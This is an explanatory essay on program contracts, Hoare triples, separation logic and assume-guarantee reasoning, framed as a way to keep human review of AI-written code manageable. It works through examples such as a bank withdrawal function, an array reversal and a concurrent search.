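# Interface contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning as ways to review AI work part by part

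## How review time grows, and what a contract is

Programmers divide a large program into modules, which are functions, files or services that other parts of the program can use without knowing how they work inside. A contract is an explicit statement of what a module may assume and what it must deliver in return. With contracts, a reviewer can in principle judge each module by itself. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the theory of when these separate judgements justify a judgement about the whole system. These ideas grew out of work on program proofs from the late 1960s. They matter again because AI systems now write a great deal of code, and people have to decide whether to accept it.

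AI models are completing longer pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could finish tasks of about a working week by November 2026, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, and researchers who contribute code faster than before.

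AI agents are not yet dependable on longer tasks, so someone still has to review their work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for an employee.

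Review time is the human time needed to decide whether a piece of work is acceptable. It depends on the size of the work and on how much of the rest a reviewer must understand to judge each part. METR, for a different purpose, distinguishes long tasks from collections of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. Their independence also makes them easy to review, since each answer can be checked alone and twice as many answers take twice as long. METR's long tasks are units of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", such as debugging a system in which every fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Contracts are an attempt to let reviewers check the finished product of such a task in separate parts, which might be possible even though the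 work itself could not easily be split.

Running a program on examples does not remove the need to review it. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Tests can therefore cover only a sample of cases, and confidence about the rest has to come from the internal structure.

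### A contract for one function

Suppose a bank's program contains a function that takes money out of an account. Its contract might read:

```
withdraw(account, amount)
  requires  0 < amount  and  amount <= balance(account)
  ensures   balance(account) = old balance(account) - amount
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which must be true when other code, the caller, calls the function. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which must be true when the function returns; "old" marks the value from before the call. If the account holds 500, a call for 120 must leave 380. These lines still allow the function to change another customer's account, so a full contract also has a frame condition, which lists what the function may change.

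The interface of `withdraw` is everything about the function that other modules can use or rely on, including how long a call takes and whether it writes a log entry. The contract is the part of the interface that somebody has written down.

Each line of the contract assigns a duty to either the caller or `withdraw`, and whichever fails its duty has the bug. A call for 600 from the account with 500 in it breaks the precondition, so the bug is in the caller. If a valid call for 120 leaves 379 instead of 380, it breaks the postcondition, so the bug is in `withdraw`. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) set out this rule for the programming language Eiffel, whose design is based on such contracts.

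A second function, `pay_rent`, calls `withdraw`. Its reviewer has to confirm that the amount is positive and that the account holds enough at the moment of the call, and can then assume that the balance drops by exactly the rent. The reviewer doesn't read the body of `withdraw`, however long it is. Whoever reviews `withdraw` assumes the precondition and checks only that the body delivers the postcondition, without considering who calls it or why. Both reviewers are doing a local check, which is a check of one module that uses only its own body, its contract and the contracts of the modules it uses.

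The first reviewer can leave that file closed because of a principle that Meyer calls No Hidden Clauses. If the contract is complete, a caller that meets the listed conditions gets the listed result, and nobody may add conditions afterwards. Meyer's example is a courier who accepts parcels up to five kilos for a fixed fee and cannot then refuse one for a reason that isn't in the agreement. If `withdraw` also failed on the last day of the month, a reviewer couldn't learn this from its contract, and local checks of its callers would be slightly less reliable than they seemed.

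Meyer also concludes that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an if-statement in the body, never in both. Many programmers resist this rule, which goes against defensive programming, the habit of making every module recheck whatever it receives. Meyer objects that redundant checks add code, and with it complexity and more places for things to go wrong. The rule gives a reviewer less to read, but it also allows the function to do anything after a bad call, since its postcondition applies only when the precondition held. This is risky for code that an AI system wrote in bulk, unless a person or a tool checks that every call meets the precondition.

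### Counting the steps of reasoning

A small calculation in Dijkstra's two-page note *On Understanding Programs* (EWD 264) shows how much effort a summary of this kind can save. Dijkstra wants the effort E of understanding a program to grow at most in proportion to its length L. He writes that "we had better admit defeat" if the best anyone can manage is effort that grows with the square of L.

Dijkstra measures E in steps of reasoning. By his convention, establishing what a sequence of N statements does takes N steps if the reader already knows the net effect of each statement. An if-statement that chooses between two actions with known effects takes two steps, one for each outcome of the condition.

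The test program consists of N if-statements in a row. For example, a bank's monthly run might charge a fee if the account is overdrawn and otherwise pay interest, then waive the card charge if the customer is a student and otherwise deduct it. There are two ways to understand the program.

- **With summaries.** The reader takes each if-statement alone, works through its two cases, and replaces it with one abstract statement of its net effect ("the balance now includes the fee or interest due"). That costs 2N steps. What remains is a plain sequence of N statements with known effects, which costs another N. The total is 3N.
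- **Path by path.** The reader follows every route through the program. Each if-statement doubles the number of routes, so there are 2^N of them, and each route is a sequence of N actions that takes N steps to understand. The total is N times 2^N.

For twenty if-statements that is 60 steps against 20,971,520. Dijkstra expected the reader to protest that nobody would be so foolish as to go path by path, and was glad of the protest, because every attempt to improve on that method ends up introducing summaries. (The note closes with the admission that its author could not tell whether the example was deep or trivial, and thought it was probably both.)

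The net effect of an if-statement serves as its postcondition, so the calculation applies quite directly to modules. But it can understate the work, because it counts each use of a summary as one step, however long the summary is, and doesn't count the steps needed to find one. The bank example has a short summary that is easy to find. If-statements that all read and write the same six variables may have no description much shorter than the code itself, and in that case they can't be reviewed in 3N steps.

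Dijkstra knew that the example did not settle the general question. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he disputed the suggestion that some law of nature makes the effort to conceive or understand a program grow with the square of its length. Nobody had proved such a law, and he had looked for a fundamental reason why abstraction must fall short and had not found one. He therefore adopted the assumption, "up till now not disproved by experience", that the effort need grow only in proportion to length. The lecture argues for this assumption but presents it only as a hope.

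Dijkstra's earlier *Notes* give more exact conditions. A reader can understand a sequence of parts one at a time if there are few enough parts and the statement of what each one does is concise enough. The *Notes* also compare using a named operation to using a theorem, which people can apply without rereading its intricate proof. But a theorem with ten pages of conditions is not much of a tool, because whoever uses it has to check all ten pages every time.

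### How many lines a reviewer reads

Those two provisos, few parts and concise statements, turn into quantities in a simple model of reading. Let a system have n modules. Each has a body of b lines and a contract of s lines, and each uses d other modules. To check one module locally, a reviewer reads its body, its own contract and the contracts of the d modules it uses, which makes b + s + ds lines. For the whole system the total is

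n(b + s + ds).

If each module has a 200-line body, a 20-line contract and four dependencies, a reviewer reads 200 + 20 + (4 × 20) = 300 lines per module, or 30,000 lines for a hundred modules.

For comparison, take a hundred modules without contracts, arranged in a chain so that each uses the one below it. Suppose that judging a module means reading its body and rereading every body beneath it. The reviewer reads 200 lines for the bottom module, 400 for the next, and 20,000 for the top one, or 1,010,000 in total. At 300 lines an hour (a round figure for illustration), that takes nearly 3,400 hours, compared with 100 hours with contracts.

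The chain is a bad case for review without contracts, so the comparison somewhat overstates their benefit. A reviewer with perfect memory could read all hundred bodies once, 20,000 lines in all, and finish sooner than the colleague with the contracts. Some very good engineers may come close to that at this size. The case for contracts depends on people forgetting, on the work being too big for one person to remember, or on several people sharing it. Contracts also help when the work changes. If somebody rewrites one body and leaves its contract alone, the new review covers 300 lines, whereas without contracts a change near the bottom of the chain means reconsidering everything above it.

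Whether the total stays proportional to n depends on d and s. If each module uses four others, ten times as many modules require ten times as much reading. If each module instead uses a tenth of the others, d grows with n, and the formula becomes 220n + 2n².

| What the reviewer reads | 100 modules | 1,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Every body once, with perfect memory | 20,000 lines | 200,000 lines |
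| Bodies and contracts, d = 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Bodies and contracts, d = a tenth of n | 42,000 | 2,220,000 |
| A chain, rereading every body below | 1,010,000 | 100,100,000 |

Growing dependencies make little difference at a hundred modules. But going from a hundred modules to a thousand multiplies the reading by about 53, following the square law at which Dijkstra proposed to admit defeat. The chain also follows a square law, with 100n² compared with 2n² for contracts. Contracts without a limit on dependencies therefore reduce the reading perhaps fiftyfold, but it still grows with the square of the number of modules. That tenfold increase in size would take roughly a year if the size of AI work grew as fast as the length of the tasks.

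Long contracts also increase review time. If each contract grew to 200 lines, as long as the body it describes, reviewing the hundred modules with four dependencies each would require reading 120,000 lines, six times as many as reading the code once. Review time therefore grows linearly only if contract length and the number of dependencies per module are both limited, and whether real systems keep either within limits is an empirical question.

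Review time depends on more than the number of lines. Twenty lines of dense logic can take longer to understand than two hundred lines of ordinary code. The reviewer also has to be surer of each part as the number of parts grows. As Dijkstra pointed out, if each component is correct with probability p, a program of N components is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A hundred modules that are each 99% likely to be correct give a program that is only 37% likely to be correct. To keep the whole program at 90%, each module needs about 99.9% when there are a hundred modules and 99.99% when there are a thousand. If human readers need extra time to reach that extra certainty, review time grows faster than the amount of code to read. This is one reason for interest in verifiers, programs that check mechanically whether code meets its contract for every permitted input. With a verifier, the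 human would also no longer have to read the bodies, which in the example leaves 10,000 lines of contracts to read out of the 30,000 lines.

### Where opinions divide

In *Design by Contract*, a conversation with Venners, Meyer argues that good components are not enough and that every interaction between two of them needs an explicit list of each one's obligations to the other. Supporters of contracts argue that such lists let reviewers check each part locally, without holding the whole system in mind, so human review grows only as fast as the work does and can keep up with AI output.

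Some sceptics reply that contracts only move the review work, because somebody must still read them all and decide whether they specify the right behaviour. A wrong contract that the code meets perfectly is arguably worse than none. Other sceptics worry more about what contracts leave out. A payment system can fail under load, or leak a customer's balance through its error messages, even when every function in it meets its precondition and postcondition.

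People also disagree about whether requiring an AI system to deliver its work in modules with contracts makes it less capable. It may succeed less often, take longer or produce slower programs than a system that is free to write as it likes. Dijkstra would have expected the requirement to help. In his Turing lecture, he conceded that a proof demanded after the program is finished only adds to the programmer's burden, but argued that when proof and program grow together, the proof guides the design and reduces the work. He predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would build the hardest systems of his day with a few per cent of the labour, virtually free of bugs. That did not happen, so anyone who makes the same promise for AI systems should support it with measurements.

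## The case for contracts: checking one function at a time

A theorem supports the use of contracts for programs that do one thing at a time. If every function passes its own local check, the program meets its top-level specification, which covers the whole system and is the one its user cares about. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty years of Hoare's logic*, trace the idea to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing asked how anyone could make sure that a routine was right. Turing proposed that the programmer write down assertions "which can be checked individually", and that the correctness of the whole should follow easily from them. He also wanted the programmer to name a quantity that keeps falling until the machine stops. Programmers using today's verifiers still supply both the assertions and the falling quantity.

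### Hoare triples

Twenty years later the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation that most of the field now uses. In its modern form it is {P} f {Q}, where P is a precondition, f is a piece of program and Q is a postcondition. It means that if P is true when f starts, Q will be true when f finishes. One triple about the bank function from the previous section is

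{balance = 500} withdraw(account, 120) {balance = 380}.

Hoare's reading does not guarantee that f finishes, as his own example shows. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and as long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that at the end x = r + y × q and r is less than y, assuming only that the numbers are non-negative integers. If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. The theorem still holds because it applies only to runs that finish.

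A proof of this kind establishes partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, its result is right. Total correctness adds that the program does finish. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* proves total correctness for the division program by adding the precondition that y is above 0 and noting that r then falls on every pass but never below 0. This takes little extra work here, but a reviewer still needs to know which kind of correctness a tool has proved, since a payment run that is only partially correct could hang. From here on, {P} f {Q} means total correctness unless stated otherwise.

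### The call rule

The reviewer of `pay_rent` in the previous section was in effect following the call rule, which is to prove the callee's precondition at the call and then assume its postcondition and frame condition, without ever reading its body. *Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, part of the documentation for the verifier ESBMC, divides the work into two operations, "enforce" and "replace".

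The tool checks each function's body against its contract once. At every call elsewhere in the program, it uses the contract in place of the function. It proves the precondition, discards any facts it had established about the locations in the frame condition, and then assumes the postcondition about them. It keeps its facts about all other locations.

A C++ example shows how much depends on the first of those steps. *On Contracts and Safety* (Teodorescu, 2026) considers a function f that looks up position x in a list and requires x to be at least 0, and a function g that returns −x. Each is safe under its own contract, yet f(g(10)) tries to read position −10. The error is in a third function, the one that contains the expression f(g(10)), because it never established that g's result was at least 0. Teodorescu concludes that composition always happens between a caller and a callee, never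 directly between f and g. A checker who followed the call rule would have stopped at the call to f, unable to prove its precondition.

Whoever checks the caller relies only on the called function's contract. The contract may leave out some of what the function's body does, so the check can fail on a program that works. ESBMC's documentation warns of such false alarms and recommends tightening the contract.

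### Swap, reverse and main

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with a C program that reverses an array. Here it is in the notation of `withdraw`, with a "changes" line for the frame condition. Array positions count from 0, and n/2 is rounded down.

```
 1  swap(a, i, j)
 2    requires  i and j are valid positions in a
 3    ensures   a[i] = old a[j]  and  a[j] = old a[i]
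 4    changes   only a[i] and a[j]
 5    tmp := a[i]
 6    a[i] := a[j]
 7    a[j] := tmp

 8  reverse(a, n)
 9    requires  n >= 0  and  0 to n-1 are valid positions in a
10    ensures   a[k] = old a[n-1-k]  for every k from 0 to n-1
11    changes   only a[0] to a[n-1]
12    i := 0
13    while i < n/2
14      swap(a, i, n-1-i)
15      i := i + 1

16  main()
17    a := [1, 2, 3]
18    reverse(a, 3)
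19    assert  a = [3, 2, 1]
```

`swap` calls no other functions, so checking it only requires reading three assignments. Line 5 saves the old a[i] in `tmp`, line 6 puts the old a[j] in a[i], and line 7 puts the old a[i] in a[j], so the two values are exchanged as line 3 requires. The body writes to no other part of the array, so line 4 also holds. Line 2 is needed because reading or writing at an invalid position is an error in C.

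`reverse` takes more thought because it has a loop. Its checker needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Lin and colleagues omit theirs for brevity, but this one works: before each pass, the i outermost pairs have been swapped and everything between them is unchanged. This is trivially true when i is 0. The checker then reasons about each pass as follows.

1. Since i is less than n/2, both i and n−1−i lie between 0 and n−1. Line 9 makes those positions valid, so the precondition of `swap` holds.
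2. By line 3, the two elements change places. Both came from the untouched middle, so each position now holds the other's original value.
3. By line 4, nothing else in the array has changed. The pairs exchanged earlier are still in their new places, and the rest of the middle is still untouched. The invariant therefore holds for i + 1.

The loop ends because n/2 − i falls by one on every pass and the loop stops when this value reaches 0. By then the loop has swapped every pair. If n is odd, the centre element is already in the correct position, because reversing the range leaves the centre where it is. This proves line 10, and line 11 follows because every call to `swap` changed positions inside the range.

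In `main`, the array has three elements, so the call meets the requirement on line 9. With n = 3, line 10 then gives a[0] = 3, a[1] = 2 and a[2] = 1, which is the assertion on line 19.

| Function | Lines its checker reads | What the checker proves | What the checker assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `swap` | 1–7 | Two elements change places, and nothing else changes | Valid positions (line 2) |
| `reverse` | 1–4 and 8–15 | Each call to `swap` has valid positions, and the array ends up reversed | A valid range (line 9) and the contract of `swap` |
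| `main` | 8–11 and 16–19 | The call to `reverse` has a valid range, and the result is [3, 2, 1] | The contract of `reverse` |

The three checkers read 27 lines in total to review a 19-line program, so the contracts don't reduce the reading at this size. But whoever checks `main` reads only eight lines, none of them from `swap` or its contract, and would still read only eight if the bodies of `swap` and `reverse` were each two thousand lines long.

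Since each check depends only on contracts, people or machines can also do the checks in any order. Lin and colleagues therefore gave every function its own AI agent, which starts immediately with guessed contracts for the functions its own function calls and corrects the guesses later. They tested the system on a program of more than 20,000 lines that reads X.509 certificates (the files that websites use to prove their identity). It ruled out nearly all possible run-time errors within hours, where experts had previously needed months. Run-time errors are failures such as division by zero or access to invalid memory, so ruling them out is weaker than proving that the program accepts the right certificates.

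### From local checks to the whole program

The three checks together prove that the program never prints a wrong array. The proof is by induction over the call graph, the diagram of which function calls which. A function has height 0 if it calls nothing, and otherwise its height is one more than that of the highest function it calls. `swap` has height 0, `reverse` 1 and `main` 2.

The claim is that if a function's precondition is true when it starts, its postcondition and frame condition will be true when it finishes. The local check of a function at height 0 relies on no other function, so it is already a complete proof. Now suppose the claim holds for all functions below some height, and take a function at that height. Its checker proved each callee's precondition at each call, and proved the function's own postcondition by assuming only that the callees meet their contracts. The callees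 are all at lower heights, so that assumption is true and the claim holds for this function too. Repeating this step extends the claim to `main`, whose contract or final assertion is the top-level specification.

With contracts, a reviewer checks each function once, no matter how many places call it. Suppose twenty functions form a chain in which each calls the next one twice. A reviewer who followed every call into the body would go through 1,048,575 bodies, because the number doubles at each step, as the number of paths did with Dijkstra's if-statements. A reviewer using contracts would make only twenty checks. Hoare had this in mind in 1969, when he described the proof of a subroutine as a lemma for the proof of any program that calls it.

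Recursion breaks the induction, because a function that calls itself has no height. Hoare's rule of 1971 allows the checker to assume the function's contract for the inner calls while proving the body. This is circular in a way. For example, a function's whole body might be a call to itself, with the postcondition 0 = 1. The checker assumes that the inner call establishes 0 = 1, so the body does too, and the function passes. This is harmless for partial correctness, because the function never returns and so no caller can use the false result.

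Total correctness needs a measure, Turing's falling quantity. In *Proof Rules for Recursive Procedures* (Hesselink, 1993), the measure is an integer that gets smaller at every recursive call, and a function whose measure is below 0 makes no recursive calls. The induction then works again, with calls ordered by their measure instead of functions by their height.

One of Hesselink's examples is a function that the American computer scientist John McCarthy devised as a puzzle for verifiers. Given a whole number x above 100, it returns x − 10. Given any other x, it calls itself on x + 11 and then calls itself again on the result. Its contract is that it returns the larger of 91 and x − 10. Tracing the function by hand from x = 1 means following 201 calls. The local check is much shorter, using 100 − x as the measure:

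- For x up to 100, the inner call has a smaller measure, because x + 11 is larger than x. The checker may therefore assume that it returns z, the larger of 91 and x + 1.
- Since z is at least x + 1, the outer call has a smaller measure as well. Since z is at most 101, z − 10 is at most 91, and the outer call returns 91. For any x up to 100, that is the result the contract requires.

When two functions call each other, each may look harmless alone, so it's easy to overlook whether they terminate. Proving that they do requires a measure that decreases with each call in the cycle. Whoever checks one function needs to see the other's measure, so it belongs in the contract. Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, treats termination measures as part of a specification. A programmer can skip the proof by writing `decreases *`, but according to the *Specifications* chapter of the Dafny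 manual, any method that calls the unproved one must then also be declared as possibly non-terminating. Someone reading the top-level method can therefore see that a method further down might never finish, without having to search for it.

### Frame conditions and separation logic

Without line 4, the proof of `reverse` would fail on the second pass, because the contract would allow `swap` to overwrite a[0] as well as exchange its two elements. The checker could then no longer assume that the first pair was still in place. Adding the missing facts to the postcondition is impractical, since `swap` also leaves alone the rest of memory, the customer database and anything other programmers add later, and the list of things that may change is far shorter.

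Under the matching proof rule for simple variables, if {P} C {Q} holds and a further fact R mentions no variable that the program C modifies, then R is still true afterwards. The computer scientist John Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, calls this rule vital for scaling proofs up, then shows that it fails when a program changes memory through references. Two names can refer to the same location, which is called aliasing. For example, if `anna` and `ben` both refer to a couple's joint account with 500 in it, withdrawing 120 through `anna` leaves 380 under `ben` too, although the call never mentioned `ben`.

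Aliasing is easy to overlook in review. *Groovy 6 features for formal method advocates* (King, 2026) gives a two-line function that sets account a to 100 and account b to 200, with the postcondition that they hold those amounts. The verifier rejected it with a counterexample in which a and b were aliases for the same account. The fix is a precondition that a and b are different accounts. Two accounts need only one such condition, but a thousand accounts need 499,500, one for each pair.

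Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to make this manageable. It adds a second kind of "and", written *. The assertion P * R means that memory divides into two parts with no location in common, and that P is true of one part and R of the other. The notation anna ↦ 500 describes a piece of memory that consists of a single location, named by `anna`, with 500 in it. O'Hearn's frame rule then allows this inference:

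from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R},

provided that C modifies no variable mentioned in R. Suppose a reviewer has checked `withdraw` with one account in mind:

{anna ↦ 500} withdraw(anna, 120) {anna ↦ 380}.

Now let R be ben ↦ 300. The frame rule gives, with no further look at `withdraw`,

{anna ↦ 500 * ben ↦ 300} withdraw(anna, 120) {anna ↦ 380 * ben ↦ 300}.

For the couple with the joint account, the new precondition is false, because one location cannot lie in two separate parts of memory. Anyone checking the caller will fail to prove the precondition, so they won't reach the wrong conclusion about Ben's balance.

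The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that C, started in the memory that P describes, doesn't touch any existing location outside it. Touching one would count as a fault, and the triple excludes faults. `withdraw` therefore runs correctly with Anna's account as the only thing in memory. If someone adds Ben's account to the memory, `withdraw` takes the same steps and doesn't touch Ben's account.

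O'Hearn's review article *Separation Logic* (2019) shows how the frame rule keeps contracts short, using a recursive function that deletes a tree of linked records. The function's contract mentions only the tree, which is in memory before the call and has been freed afterwards. The body deletes the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. At each recursive call the checker applies the same contract to one branch, and the frame rule guarantees that everything outside that branch is unchanged. Without the rule, the contract would need extra clauses to say so. The article also reports that Infer, an automatic analyser based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users. Infer looks for certain kinds of error and doesn't try to prove full correctness, but it shows that this style of reasoning works on very large programs that change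 every day.

### Duties, benefits and two ways of checking

Meyer's design by contract turned Hoare's triples, which describe what mathematicians can prove, into a working practice for programmers. Each duty a contract assigns to the caller or the function's author benefits the other. For example, callers of `withdraw` must meet its precondition, so its author need not write code for negative amounts or overdrawn accounts.

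Meyer says that a caller has to guarantee the precondition, which is different from testing it. This is his answer to the common complaint that preconditions make every caller repeat the same test. Suppose an account has the class invariant that its balance is never negative. A class invariant is a condition that every publicly available operation must leave true. If a function deposits the rent into the account and then withdraws it, the balance after the deposit must be at least the rent. The function can call `withdraw` without a test because the precondition follows from what it already knows.

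A program can check such contracts as it runs and raise an error at the first violation, or a verifier can prove beforehand that the code satisfies them. Eiffel, Meyer's language, checks contracts at run time, and by default it checks only preconditions. Meyer's reason is that a published library has usually had most of its bugs removed, while the new program calling it still has bugs that often show up as bad arguments.

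Run-time checks are easy to adopt, but they cover only inputs that have occurred. King's account of Groovy, a language for the Java platform, gives the example of binary search, which needs the midpoint of two positions. Java's standard library used the obvious formula, (low + high) / 2, for nine years before anyone noticed that for huge arrays the sum exceeds the largest number the integer type can store, and the midpoint comes out negative. A run-time check would not have caught this until somebody searched such an array. The add-on groovy-verify, which passes the contracts to a theorem prover, rejects the formula at once and shows that it fails for low = 1 and high = 2,147,483,647.

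Some conditions also take too long to check during a run. Binary search requires a sorted list, and Teodorescu points out that confirming the order takes longer than the search. In C++26, the 2026 version of the language, whoever builds the program can typically switch off all the checks, and a library's author cannot prevent it.

Whether a contract is proved or checked at run time affects review time more than the notation does. If it is proved, the reviewer can skip the function's body. A run-time check only ensures that certain errors stop the program instead of spreading, which is valuable for a bank, but the reviewer still has to read the code. The two methods combine well. In King's setup, programmers write each contract once, the prover proves the ones it can, and the rest remain as run-time checks.

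### Replacing a module without reviewing its callers

A large part of the supporters' case concerns changes to programs. Hoare noted in 1969 that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Meyer's substitution rule extends this to replacements with a better contract, meaning one with a weaker precondition, a stronger postcondition, or both.

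A function can be replaced without rechecking its callers if the new version requires no more than the old one and guarantees no less, just as a courier firm can hand a job to a subcontractor who accepts heavier parcels and delivers them sooner. In Hoare's terms, suppose the old contract was {P} f {Q} and the new one is {P′} f {Q′}. If P implies P′, every caller that established P has also established P′. If Q′ implies Q, every caller that relied on Q still gets it. The new version may also change fewer things than the old frame condition allowed, but not more. When all three conditions hold, the existing proofs about callers remain valid.

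Eiffel builds the rule into its grammar. When a programmer redefines an inherited function, the language joins any new precondition to the old one with "or" and any new postcondition to the old one with "and", so no redefinition can break the rule.

The rule also catches changes that look harmless. Suppose an AI system replaces the body of `swap` with a well-known trick that exchanges two numbers without a temporary variable by applying bitwise exclusive or three times. If i and j are the same position, the trick sets the element to zero. The contract of `swap` permits i = j, so the new body fails its local check. The AI system could fix this by adding the precondition that i and j differ, but that strengthens the precondition, which the rule forbids unless someone rechecks the callers.

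In this program the change would have been harmless, because `reverse` always calls `swap` with i smaller than n−1−i. The local check is stricter than the program needs, which may annoy a developer in a hurry. The developer can keep the temporary variable, or adopt the trick and recheck every function that calls `swap`. Rechecking is quick with one caller, but in a library with four hundred it would use up most of the time that the contracts had saved.

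The substitution rule protects callers only in ways the contract covers, so it would allow a new `swap` that takes a full second per call. The rule also assumes that nothing else changes the array while `reverse` is running.

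## The case for contracts when parts run at the same time

The proofs about `withdraw` and `reverse` hold only if nothing else touches the data while the functions run. Suppose Anna and Ben withdraw 120 and 200 from their joint account at the same moment, when it holds 500. The body of `withdraw` reads the balance, subtracts the amount and writes the result back, and the two calls can mix their steps like this:

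| Step | Anna's call | Ben's call | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 500 | | 500 |
| 2 | | reads 500 | 500 |
| 3 | writes 380 and returns | | 380 |
| 4 | | writes 300 and returns | 300 |

The couple have taken out 320, but the balance has fallen by only 200. Yet both calls met their contract. Anna's call started at 500 and left 380, and Ben's started at 500 and left 300. A postcondition compares the account only at the start and end of a call, and the mistake happened in between. Preconditions are no safer, because another part of the program may empty the account after a caller confirms that it holds enough but before the call begins.

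Computer scientists call this mixing of steps interleaving. Two parts with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two parts with ten steps each in 184,756, so a reviewer can't check the orders one at a time. Model checkers, which are programs that search every state a system can reach, run into a similar problem. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) explain in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* that the size of the whole system is the product of the sizes of its parts. Ten parts with 100 states each could have 10^20 states between them.

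### Rely and guarantee conditions

In the 1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries extended Hoare's logic to parallel programs. In their method, a checker first proves each part correct as if it ran alone, then shows that no step of one part can falsify an assertion in the proof of another. The second check has to consider all the parts together. With ten parts of twenty steps each and one assertion per step, the checker must compare each of the 200 assertions with the 180 steps in the other nine parts, for a total of 36,000 comparisons. Jones objected in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) that this check comes so late that a failure can expose a wrong assumption on which people have already built further work.

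Two proposals from the early 1980s put the assumptions about interference into the contract instead. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy's 1981 proposal covered processes that only exchange messages. Each contract states an assumption and a guarantee about the history of messages, and the guarantee must hold up to and including the next message as long as the assumption has held for every message so far. Jones took a similar approach for parts that share variables, where interference is harder to control.

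Jones adds two clauses to a contract. The rely condition describes the changes that other parts may make while this part runs, and the guarantee condition describes the changes that this part may make. Both compare an earlier state with a later one, however many steps lie between them. For `withdraw` they might be:

```
withdraw(account, amount)
  relies on    nothing else changes balance(account)
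  guarantees   balance(account) never rises, and no other account changes
```

Before anyone writes the bodies, a checker confirms that the parts can coexist, which means that each part's guarantee implies every other part's rely condition. Ben's call guarantees only that the balance never rises. Anna's call relies on the balance staying the same, which doesn't follow, so the check fails. It finds the bug from two lines of contract, and nobody has to imagine the fatal order of steps. One repair is a lock that makes Ben's call wait until Anna's has finished. (An AI system that had to deliver concurrent modules with contracts would need to write these clauses too.)

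Jones's example is a parallel search of an array for the lowest position whose element passes some test. Each task searches its own subset of the positions. All the tasks share a variable t, which holds the lowest successful position found so far and starts at one more than the length of the array.

```
search(share)
  relies on    the elements in this share do not change, and t never rises
  guarantees   any change to t lowers it to a position that passes the test
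  ensures      t is no higher than any position in this share that passes
```

The tasks can run at the same time because none of them writes to the array and each only lowers t. When they have all finished, t is no higher than any successful position. Every value a task wrote to t was a successful position, so t is the lowest one, or still has its starting value if no element passes. This argument holds for any order of steps and any number of tasks.

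Writing a body that keeps the guarantee is harder. Suppose the elements at positions 4 and 7 pass. The task that finds 7 must check that t is still above 7 before it writes, but another task may set t to 4 between the check and the write, and then the write would raise t again. Jones gives two solutions. One has a separate task hold t, accept proposed values and keep the lowest. The other gives each task its own variable and takes the minimum at the end. With separate variables, each task relies on no other task writing to its variable, a condition the original contract could not express. The checker therefore has to repeat the coexistence proof. So a choice about how to store shared data, which looks like a detail inside one module, can require checking all the modules together again.

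Checking that ten parts can coexist takes at most 90 implications between short clauses, compared with 36,000 comparisons in the older method. The number of implications still grows with the square of the number of parts, unless all the parts can rely on the same condition. Each part's guarantee then needs to be checked only once, against that condition. Jones was modest about the method, which at that point covered a narrow class of problems and could not yet handle deadlock, where parts wait for each other forever.

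### A sender and a receiver

In 1985, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli wrote assume-guarantee specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. He was the first to do so, according to *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994). Assumptions and guarantees could then describe the whole course of a run.

The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. It means that whenever M is part of a system in which A holds, P holds as well. It resembles a Hoare triple, but A and P are about entire runs and not about the moments before and after a call. The basic assume-guarantee rule is

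```
⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩
⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩
------------------
⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩
```

where "true" stands for no assumption at all and M1 ∥ M2 means that the two parts run at the same time. If M1 guarantees P whenever its surroundings satisfy A, and M2 guarantees A, then together they guarantee P. The justification is short. M2 keeps A true whatever surrounds it, so A holds in the combined system. M1 is then part of a system in which A holds, so P holds too.

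*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses a small communication channel as its example. The sender accepts an input, passes it to the receiver and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. The receiver takes the input, produces an output and then sends the acknowledgement. The property P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

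The sender can't guarantee P alone. If the receiver acknowledged too early, the run could go input, send, acknowledge, input, with two inputs and no output between them. A suitable assumption A is that every output follows a send of its own, and that the receiver never acknowledges a send before producing its output. The sender's reviewer then reasons as follows:

- An output needs an earlier send, and the sender sends only after an input, so the run can't start with an output.
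- Two outputs need two sends. The sender accepts a new input before each send, so an input comes between the outputs.
- The sender accepts a second input only after an acknowledgement. By A, this comes after the output, so an output comes between the inputs.

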